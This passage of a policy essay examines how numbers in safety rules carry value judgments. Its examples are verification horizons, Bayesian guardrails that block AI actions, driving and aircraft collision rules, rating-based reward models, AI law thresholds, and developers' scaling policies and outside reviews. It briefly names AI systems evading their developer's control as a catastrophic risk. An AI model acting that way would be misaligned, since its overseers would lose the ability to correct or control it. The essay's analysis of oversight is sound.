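The time horizon raises two questions that are easy to confuse: how long the system may run before someone has to verify it again, and how far ahead to count the effects of what it does while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping the period between verifications short, since a guarantee for a week is easier to prove than one for all time. But a system that designs molecules for one day could cause harm twenty years later. The paper's definition requires the world model to cover all future effects "relevant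 to the safety specification", so a 10-year limit in the specification excludes any later effects from the proof.

The chance of an error in the world model also grows over time. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps will be safe in practice with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 1,000 steps and 37 percent for 10,000. The choice of n therefore affects how strong a guarantee the proof gives.

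The 2024 paper allows a specification to take the form of a bounded reward function, which scores what the system does, but it does not propose a discount rate. Researchers who train systems on rewards routinely discount later rewards. A common factor is 0.99 per step, which reduces the weight of a harm 500 steps away to less than 1 percent. They often choose the factor because it makes training more stable, so a number with moral consequences could enter a safety specification for purely technical reasons.

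A specification can weight harms against each other without stating a number. If a self-driving car's rulebook ranks avoiding injury strictly above obeying traffic law, no number of traffic violations can outweigh even a tiny extra risk of injury. This ranking in effect gives injury infinite weight relative to traffic violations, which few people would defend if they saw it written down.

### An illustrative hazard

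The following example is invented. A system has a constant hazard of 0.0001 a year, meaning a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a certain harm each year. The rule allows total discounted harm of at most 0.005. With an unlimited horizon and a discount rate r, the total is

0.0001 / (1 + r) + 0.0001 / (1 + r)² + … = 0.0001 / r

At Stern's 1.4 percent, the total is about 0.0071 and the system fails. At Weitzman's 6 percent, it is about 0.0017 and the system passes. The verifier's proof is valid both times, because the system, the hazard and the world model are the same and only the discount rate differs. The result changes at 2 percent, which happens to be the near-term rate that the EPA chose in 2023.

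Changing the horizon can have the same effect:

| Horizon | No discounting | 1.4% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.0050 (pass) | 0.0036 (pass) | 0.0016 (pass) |
| 100 years | 0.0100 (fail) | 0.0054 (fail) | 0.0017 (pass) |
| Unlimited | No finite total (fail) | 0.0071 (fail) | 0.0017 (pass) |

A horizon of 50 years gives full weight to harm in year 50 and none to harm in year 51. Someone who wanted the system to pass could set that horizon and keep the discount rate at 1.4 percent, or not discount at all, rather than defend a rate of 6 percent. At 1.4 percent, the system passes with any horizon up to 86 years. Critics who learned from the carbon dispute to check the discount rate might find an acceptable rate and overlook the horizon.

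It is also unclear which discount rate such a rule should use. If the harm is a death, the part of Stern's and Weitzman's rates that reflects growing wealth arguably drops out, leaving only δ. With Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, the total is 0.1, which is 20 times the limit.

### Probabilities for rival world models

The example assumes that everyone agrees on the hazard. When they don't, the result depends on how the verifier combines their views. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail contains many theories of how the world works, each with its own estimate of the chance that an action causes harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls as data come in.

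One way to combine the theories' estimates of the chance of harm is to average them, giving more probable theories more weight. But the average can be badly wrong if the true theory is one of the improbable ones. A more cautious guardrail takes the highest estimate from a set of plausible theories and blocks the action if that estimate is above a threshold C. To build the set, it ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.

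Suppose there are three theories, with these invented numbers:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The average chance of harm is 0.0085, so an averaging guardrail with C at 0.01 would allow the action. With the same data and theories, the cautious guardrail's decision depends on α. With α at 0.1, it keeps only the first theory and allows the action. With α at 0.05, it keeps the first two and blocks the action, because the second theory's estimate of 0.02 exceeds C. With α at 0.01, it keeps all three and still blocks the action, and the estimate it uses rises to 0.30.

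Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for the cautious version. If α is less than 5 percent of the true theory's prior probability, then with a probability of at least 95 percent, the estimate will be at least as high as the true chance of harm at every step. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can look up its prior. If there are 1,024 equally likely theories at the start, α has to be below about 0.00005, and with more equally likely theories it has to be lower still. The guarantee fails if the true theory is missing from the list or has a prior of zero.

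Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated gambling game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The game ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too large, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Across 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, which kept the system safe but earned little reward. Values in between sometimes performed slightly better than simple averaging and sometimes slightly worse.

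The threshold C can mislead because it limits the risk of each action, and that risk accumulates over a game. Even a guardrail given the true theory let through many explosions when C was 0.1. A 10 percent risk on every turn gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns. To keep the risk for a whole game below 1 percent, C would have to be about 0.0004. A member of the public who approved a limit on the risk of each action might not know how much total risk it allowed.

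The approach does not require a developer to write down a safety rule if the system has data about what counts as harm, but someone still has to choose the prior, α and C. C looks like a policy choice, while the prior and α look like statistical settings even though they determine how much weight the guardrail gives to a minority of experts who expect a disaster. Economists had a similar difficulty when Weitzman averaged his colleagues' preferred discount rates as if they were forecasts.

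### Who should set the numbers

Dalrymple and colleagues call for collective deliberation about risk, and argue that formal specifications make democratic oversight easier because outsiders can audit and discuss them. In other dangerous industries, developers have to state the assumptions behind a safety case, and a regulator or the public can then challenge them. Under the formal definition in the paper's appendix, a system counts as guaranteed safe if its score falls in "some permissible set", but the definition does not specify who chooses the set.

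Later publications mostly confirm that nobody has settled this. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that safety can't be assessed until society accepts a trade-off between risk and benefit, and finds little discussion of such a trade-off in AI governance. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that many AI systems ignore democratic input or provide no way to give it.

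In October 2024, the British programme that Ammann now directs offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work on questions such as how groups could deliberate about acceptable risk and how to bargain when their views cannot be reconciled. It also asked for ways to find out the public's risk curves for accidents of different sizes. It funded six teams, including one on deliberative specifications and one on combining people's safety preferences by voting. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann says the specifications should end up "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

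Voting rules also have parameters. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how to turn individual opinions into a list of options that society consents to. The simplest method accepts every option that at least a fixed share of voters approve. They note that some settings might require 90 percent and others only 40 percent. Suppose 60 percent of people would accept a yearly risk of 1 in a million from some AI system. The system would be acceptable under the 40 percent threshold but not under the 90 percent one, so the dispute would shift to which threshold to use.

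A fixed share can also fail to protect a small group that would suffer most of the harm. Dong and colleagues therefore examine a rule that gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group that makes up 30 percent of voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer more than 70 percent of the options to it. With ten options, a united group can block its two least favorite but not its eighth choice, because it prefers only seven options to that one. Whoever draws up the list can change what a minority can block. If the organizers add two options that the group prefers to its eighth choice, the group now prefers nine of the twelve to that choice and can block it.

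Voting still has some use. A threshold of 40 or 90 percent is easier for most people to understand than α, and Dong and colleagues insist that anyone should be able to trace a rejected option to the voters or options responsible. But when people vote on risk, part of the value judgment lies in the rules of the vote.

### The gap between two cars

Self-driving cars provide a working example of a value judgment in a formal safety rule. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They begin by pointing out that absolute safety is impossible, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent the cars around it from hitting it. If drivers had to prepare for the worst that everyone else might do, nobody could drive.

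The law deals with this by requiring "reasonable care", and RSS turns one interpretation of that duty into mathematics. Its first rule is not to hit someone from behind. Car 1 is following car 2, and the gap between them must be at least

gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the two cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b₂. The rear car keeps accelerating at up to a until it responds, and then brakes at b₁ or harder. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

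Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². The result depends heavily on b₁:

| Rear car's assumed braking | Calculation | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 31 + 128 − 56 | about 103 m |
| 6 m/s² | 31 + 85 − 56 | about 60 m |

At that speed, 103 meters is a gap of 3.4 seconds and 60 meters is 2 seconds, the gap that many driving instructors teach. If every car were 5 meters long and kept exactly the required gap, a lane would carry about 1,000 cars an hour with the longer gap and 1,660 with the shorter one. A cautious value of b₁ therefore means more congestion for other road users.

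Physics determines part of the choice. If rain or worn tires prevent the rear car from braking at 6 m/s², a 60-meter gap is not enough. But the choice also depends on how much braking force passengers will tolerate, how much traffic the road should carry, and how hard a reasonable driver should expect the car ahead to brake. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

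Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the rules are meant to guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem. The theorem holds for both gaps in the table, as long as the cars behave as assumed. When another driver breaks the rules, the guarantee is about blame. In the version in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), a car that follows the policy "won't be held responsible for an accident". The parameters therefore also help determine who is at fault. With a lower b₁, more following cars would count as too close, and more of their drivers would be responsible.

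In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users in a set of common driving situations. These include how hard the car ahead might brake and how long another driver might take to respond. The companies that develop self-driving systems choose the values themselves, unless a regulator sets them.

The standard makes it harder for a developer to omit an assumption by accident, and it helps critics know what to ask about. But it sets no official value, so critics could not accuse a company of departing from one. It is like a version of Circular A-4 that required a discount rate without mentioning 3 or 7 percent.

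### Collision warnings in aircraft

ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its advice depends on how its designers weighted different harms. They built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned a penalty to each unwanted event. The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Giving an alert at all and changing an instruction the pilot is already following have much smaller penalties. A computer then calculated which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the answers in a large table.

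The small penalties matter because a system that alerts too often is also dangerous. Pilots may stop trusting it, and a needless climb can bring an aircraft close to a third one. If, for illustration, the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert, an alert is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of collision by more than 1 percentage point. If the penalty for an alert is 0.001, the threshold falls to 0.1 percentage points.

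The designers chose these costs by trial and error. They ran the table produced by each set of costs through very large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar recordings, counted the collisions and alerts, and then adjusted the costs with advice from pilots and others in aviation. The final costs are settings that produced acceptable results, not estimates of what a collision or a false alarm is worth. The value judgment is in the decision about which results were acceptable, so a critic who argued that a false alarm is worth more than its listed cost would not be challenging that judgment.

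Formal verification addressed the separate question of when an instruction keeps two aircraft apart. In 2015 a team led by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin at Carnegie Mellon University worked out the positions and speeds from which a given instruction does so, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft fly and how the pilot responds, and confirmed the result with a computer-assisted proof. The team then checked a version of the real table and found cases in which its advice conflicted with the theorem. Two years later, researchers at Stanford verified properties of an experimental version for drones that used neural networks in place of the table. One was that the network should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

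Both projects checked whether advice was safe in particular situations. They did not test whether the designers had struck the right balance between preventing collisions and avoiding needless alerts, so a version that alerted twice as often might pass the same checks.

Neither the braking values in RSS nor the costs in ACAS X seem to have caused a public dispute like the one over discounting. Engineers have discussed the braking values in detail, but they have focused mainly on whether the theorem would hold on real roads, and much less on how much congestion or discomfort a safer gap is worth. In 2019, for example, Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast showed how slopes, curves and slippery roads complicate the choice of values.

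### Rules learned from human ratings

Each of the rules so far contains a number that a critic could name. Many AI systems instead learn what is acceptable from people's ratings. In a common method, raters compare two answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores, the method assumes that

probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

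Suppose answer 1 is cautious and answer 2 is more helpful but riskier. If 60 percent of raters prefer the cautious answer, its score should be about 0.41 higher. Nobody chose that number, and it doesn't appear in a list of settings. The network calculates each new answer's score from millions or billions of internal weights, few of which have a meaning of their own that an outsider could dispute.

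The value judgment is now made in choosing the raters. Suppose the raters come equally from two groups, and 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second choose the cautious answer. Overall, 60 percent choose it. If the company recruits three-quarters of its raters from the first group, the share rises to 70 percent and the difference in scores doubles to about 0.85. The mix of raters acts like a set of equity weights, although the company may have recruited whoever was available. The instructions to raters can shift the scores similarly.

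Even a complete record of the ratings might not reveal what the raters value. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data fit more than one reward function, however much data there is. Many methods for learning a reward function are also very sensitive to assumptions about how people make choices, and the resulting reward model is usually hard to interpret. The Ramsey formula has a similar ambiguity, since a 6 percent discount rate is consistent with several pairs of δ and η, but it's a smaller problem because a critic has only those two unknowns to argue about.

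Outsiders can still challenge how a company combines the ratings. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weighting groups by population, weighting them equally, seeking consensus and protecting the worst-off group reflect different priorities. It recommends that researchers report what a safety constraint rules out, who defined it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. Outsiders could also test the finished system on thousands of cases and estimate the trade-offs it makes. That would give them a number to argue about, but the company could reply that it is only an estimate and that nobody intended it.

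A specification can also combine an explicit limit with a learned definition. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications written in logic at the top level that use neural networks to recognize concepts that are hard to define, such as harm. The rule might then limit the probability of harm to one in a million, a figure that anyone could read, compare with limits in other industries and dispute. But if the developer retrained the network so that it recognized fewer events as harm, the rule would become weaker even though the published figure did not change.

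## Numerical thresholds in AI laws and company policies

AI laws and company policies already contain numbers that people have fought over. Most of these numbers determine which companies a law covers or when a developer should take extra precautions. These cases are evidence of what can happen to a number that anyone can read in a rule written in ordinary language. They are weaker evidence about settings inside a verified system, such as the prior in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, because most readers of a safety rule would never see those settings.

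| Number | Where it applies | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 training operations | EU AI Act | None |
| 10^26 training operations | California, New York, Illinois | Same figure in a 2023 presidential order |
| $500 million in yearly revenue | California, New York, Illinois | $100 million in computing costs (New York) |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | California, New York | 100 people |

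### Training compute

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of additions and multiplications. For ordinary language models, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of internal weights × number of word-pieces in the training text

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion word-pieces. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold but well under half of the American one.

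The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. During negotiations in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The European Commission said the agreed threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of the time. The negotiators had set the threshold to cover existing products, without estimating how much computing makes a model dangerous.

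A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, and can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Members of the public have no comparable procedure for arguing that a model should be covered.

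The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. No known model had used that much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, California's legislature had put the same figure into SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure and which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as a less strict successor.

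Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, had made a similar objection in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied the same year that developers can measure training compute before they release a model, so it works as a first filter for which models deserve closer testing. Their argument for using compute as a filter is persuasive, but it gives no reason to treat a model below the threshold as safe.

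A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under SB 53, California's technology department can recommend changes to which companies the law covers, but only the legislature can make them.

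### Revenue

The three state laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

New York's legislature originally chose a different test for its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a developer counted as large if it had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total. The choice of test mattered for companies that train large models but sell little. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence,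 which the cost test would probably have covered but the revenue test would not.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger safeguards. A 2026 amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

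Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and the revenue threshold spares small businesses the cost of compliance. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. A developer with $400 million in revenue would avoid the heavier duties even if it had the most capable model in the world. It would still have some obligations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model.

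Companies had an obvious reason to lobby over this number, because each could tell from its own accounts which test would cover it. People who might benefit from wider coverage could not tell as easily that they would.

### Deaths and dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

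An early California State Assembly committee analysis gave the bill's thresholds as 100 deaths or $1 billion. Amendments lowered the first figure to 50 people and left the second unchanged, according to a later Assembly analysis. New York's legislature also started with 100 people and $1 billion, but the amended RAISE Act uses California's definition. A published calculation for either figure is hard to find.

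The two figures imply a value judgment. Harm to 50 people has the same legal effect as $1 billion in damage, so the law treats one person killed or badly hurt as equivalent to $20 million of property. When the threshold was 100 people and the same $1 billion, the equivalent was $10 million. Halving the number of people therefore doubled their weight relative to property. The definition also gives a death and a serious injury equal weight.

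SB 53 sets a size of harm but not a probability, unlike the risk curves that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help somebody kill 60 people. The harm is large enough to count under the law, but the developer still has to decide whether the risk is "material", and the law gives no number for that.

The California State Assembly (2025), in its September analysis, and Brookings both misreport the definition, giving the figure as more than 50 deaths and leaving out serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and badly injured 45 would count under the law but not under their summaries.

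### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers also decide when their own models are dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. That threshold is far above the one in SB 53, so an incident could count as catastrophic under California law without being severe by OpenAI's definition.

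Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls a voluntary framework. One threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, because a developer might then lose track of how its models are changing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for the company's overall progress to double, so that its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

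Whether a company meets the threshold depends on the baseline as well as the factor of two. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some test and now gain 19.7. Progress is then 1.97 times as fast, just below the threshold. If the company revised its estimate of the old pace to 9.8 points, the factor would be 2.01, and it would meet the threshold even though its models hadn't changed.

Readers can also underestimate what a factor of two means, because the policy measures how fast models improve rather than how fast researchers work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double. Some progress comes from added computing power, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes experiments as well as labor. In a simple model where the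 two matter equally, the required speed-up in labor is the square of that figure, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Anthropic's threshold of two therefore corresponds to roughly four to nine in researcher speed, which an outsider might find a more natural measure. Cotra stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a similar measure but sets its highest level at a speedup of about five times. That level is reached if progress from one model generation to the next takes one-fifth as long as it did in 2024, for several months running. The two companies' numbers are not directly comparable because their baselines differ, and neither company had to reconcile its choice with the other's.

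Each company can revise its own threshold. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and it posts each version with a copy that marks the changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes sections on its updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company promised to publish changes before they took effect, but did not promise to consult the public.

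Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group made recommendations and the company's leaders made the decisions. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but said it would publicly announce any such change.

### What outsiders could see in autumn 2026

The evidence for Anthropic's decisions has been harder to inspect than the thresholds. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the report relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not examine. METR also found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the survey had a small sample, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such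 questions.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in that version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

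METR had access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public version had understated the acceleration. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward the view that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

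Both phrases describe the same estimate, but "less than two" implies that the company is clearly below its threshold, while "about two" implies that it could be on either side.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3. The threshold was near the middle of that range, so the published measurements could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought that it had.

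Five days later Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amended securities filing, which it had to make because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might recognize a significant acceleration only after it had occurred |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past |
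| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 at about the same time, and wrote in the accompanying document that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the document assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also took expected future models into account.

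Letting a company rely on expectations is sensible, because waiting for test results could delay precautions until after the danger had arrived. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. In the filing, Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were part of the material it had stopped METR from publishing.

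Once Anthropic met the threshold, its policy called for security research, closer study of its models' behavior and more recording of critical development work, but did not oblige the company to stop. The policy also recommended more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic would not commit to taking them alone.

### Duties to publish, report and submit to audit

State law now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks of this kind. The main duties are:

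| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

In California, a large developer's framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty to give reasons is limited because, according to the Assembly's September analysis, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could therefore justify a new threshold in a sentence.

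Developers must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Research acceleration would mostly appear in that internal use. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

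The state attorney general can seek penalties if a company fails to publish a framework, violates the one it published, or makes false statements about the risk. A resident who thinks a threshold is too lax has no procedure for making the company respond. By contrast, a federal agency that issues a regulation has to respond to significant public comments.

Illinois comes closest to giving an outsider access to the evidence. Under SB 315, an independent auditor will get unredacted versions of published documents and other necessary material, and will report whether the developer substantially followed its framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide to the law from Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. It must keep the full report for as long as the model exists and for five years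 afterward, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

An auditor could check whether a company had calculated a figure like 1.97 as its policy requires. But Akerman, another law firm, describes the audit as a test of whether developers follow "their stated protocols", so an auditor who thought 1.5 was a more prudent threshold than 2 would have no obvious ground for failing a company that had chosen 2 and applied it correctly. The formal checks of aircraft collision warnings had the same limit.

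The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further by asking developers who sign it to justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. Developers give the full justification to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress have drafted a bill to license the organizations that audit large AI developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

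### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra notes that the redactions included the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because the data included results from different stages of training and how much computing each used, which could show competitors what works. If fast progress is itself the danger, publishing that information could add to it.

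METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a narrower review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they had seen only the internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but it did redact parts of the later one, whose evaluators had more access.

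Critics answer that the public has to take the result on trust. Brinsa complains in a subtitle that people got "the verdict without the evidence". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of having the report at all, and wants Congress to consider subpoenaing the full version.

The fear of helping competitors also cannot justify everything that Anthropic left out in August. In November, METR published the factor of 1.97 in a review that Anthropic had the right to redact. If that figure was safe to publish then, it is hard to see why Anthropic could not have told readers in August that the estimate was close to two.

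Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors giving more people access without publishing everything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The evaluators could examine secret evidence without passing it to competitors, but the public would still depend on the evaluators' judgment and on whatever right they had to report a disagreement.

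The US government has been secretive about its own tests. In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement, but an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result amounts to one. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what test result would lead the government to delay a model, or whether the decision depends on a numerical threshold. If officials delayed a company's model, the company would presumably learn something about the reason, but its customers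 and competitors could not check whether the government applied the same standard to everyone.
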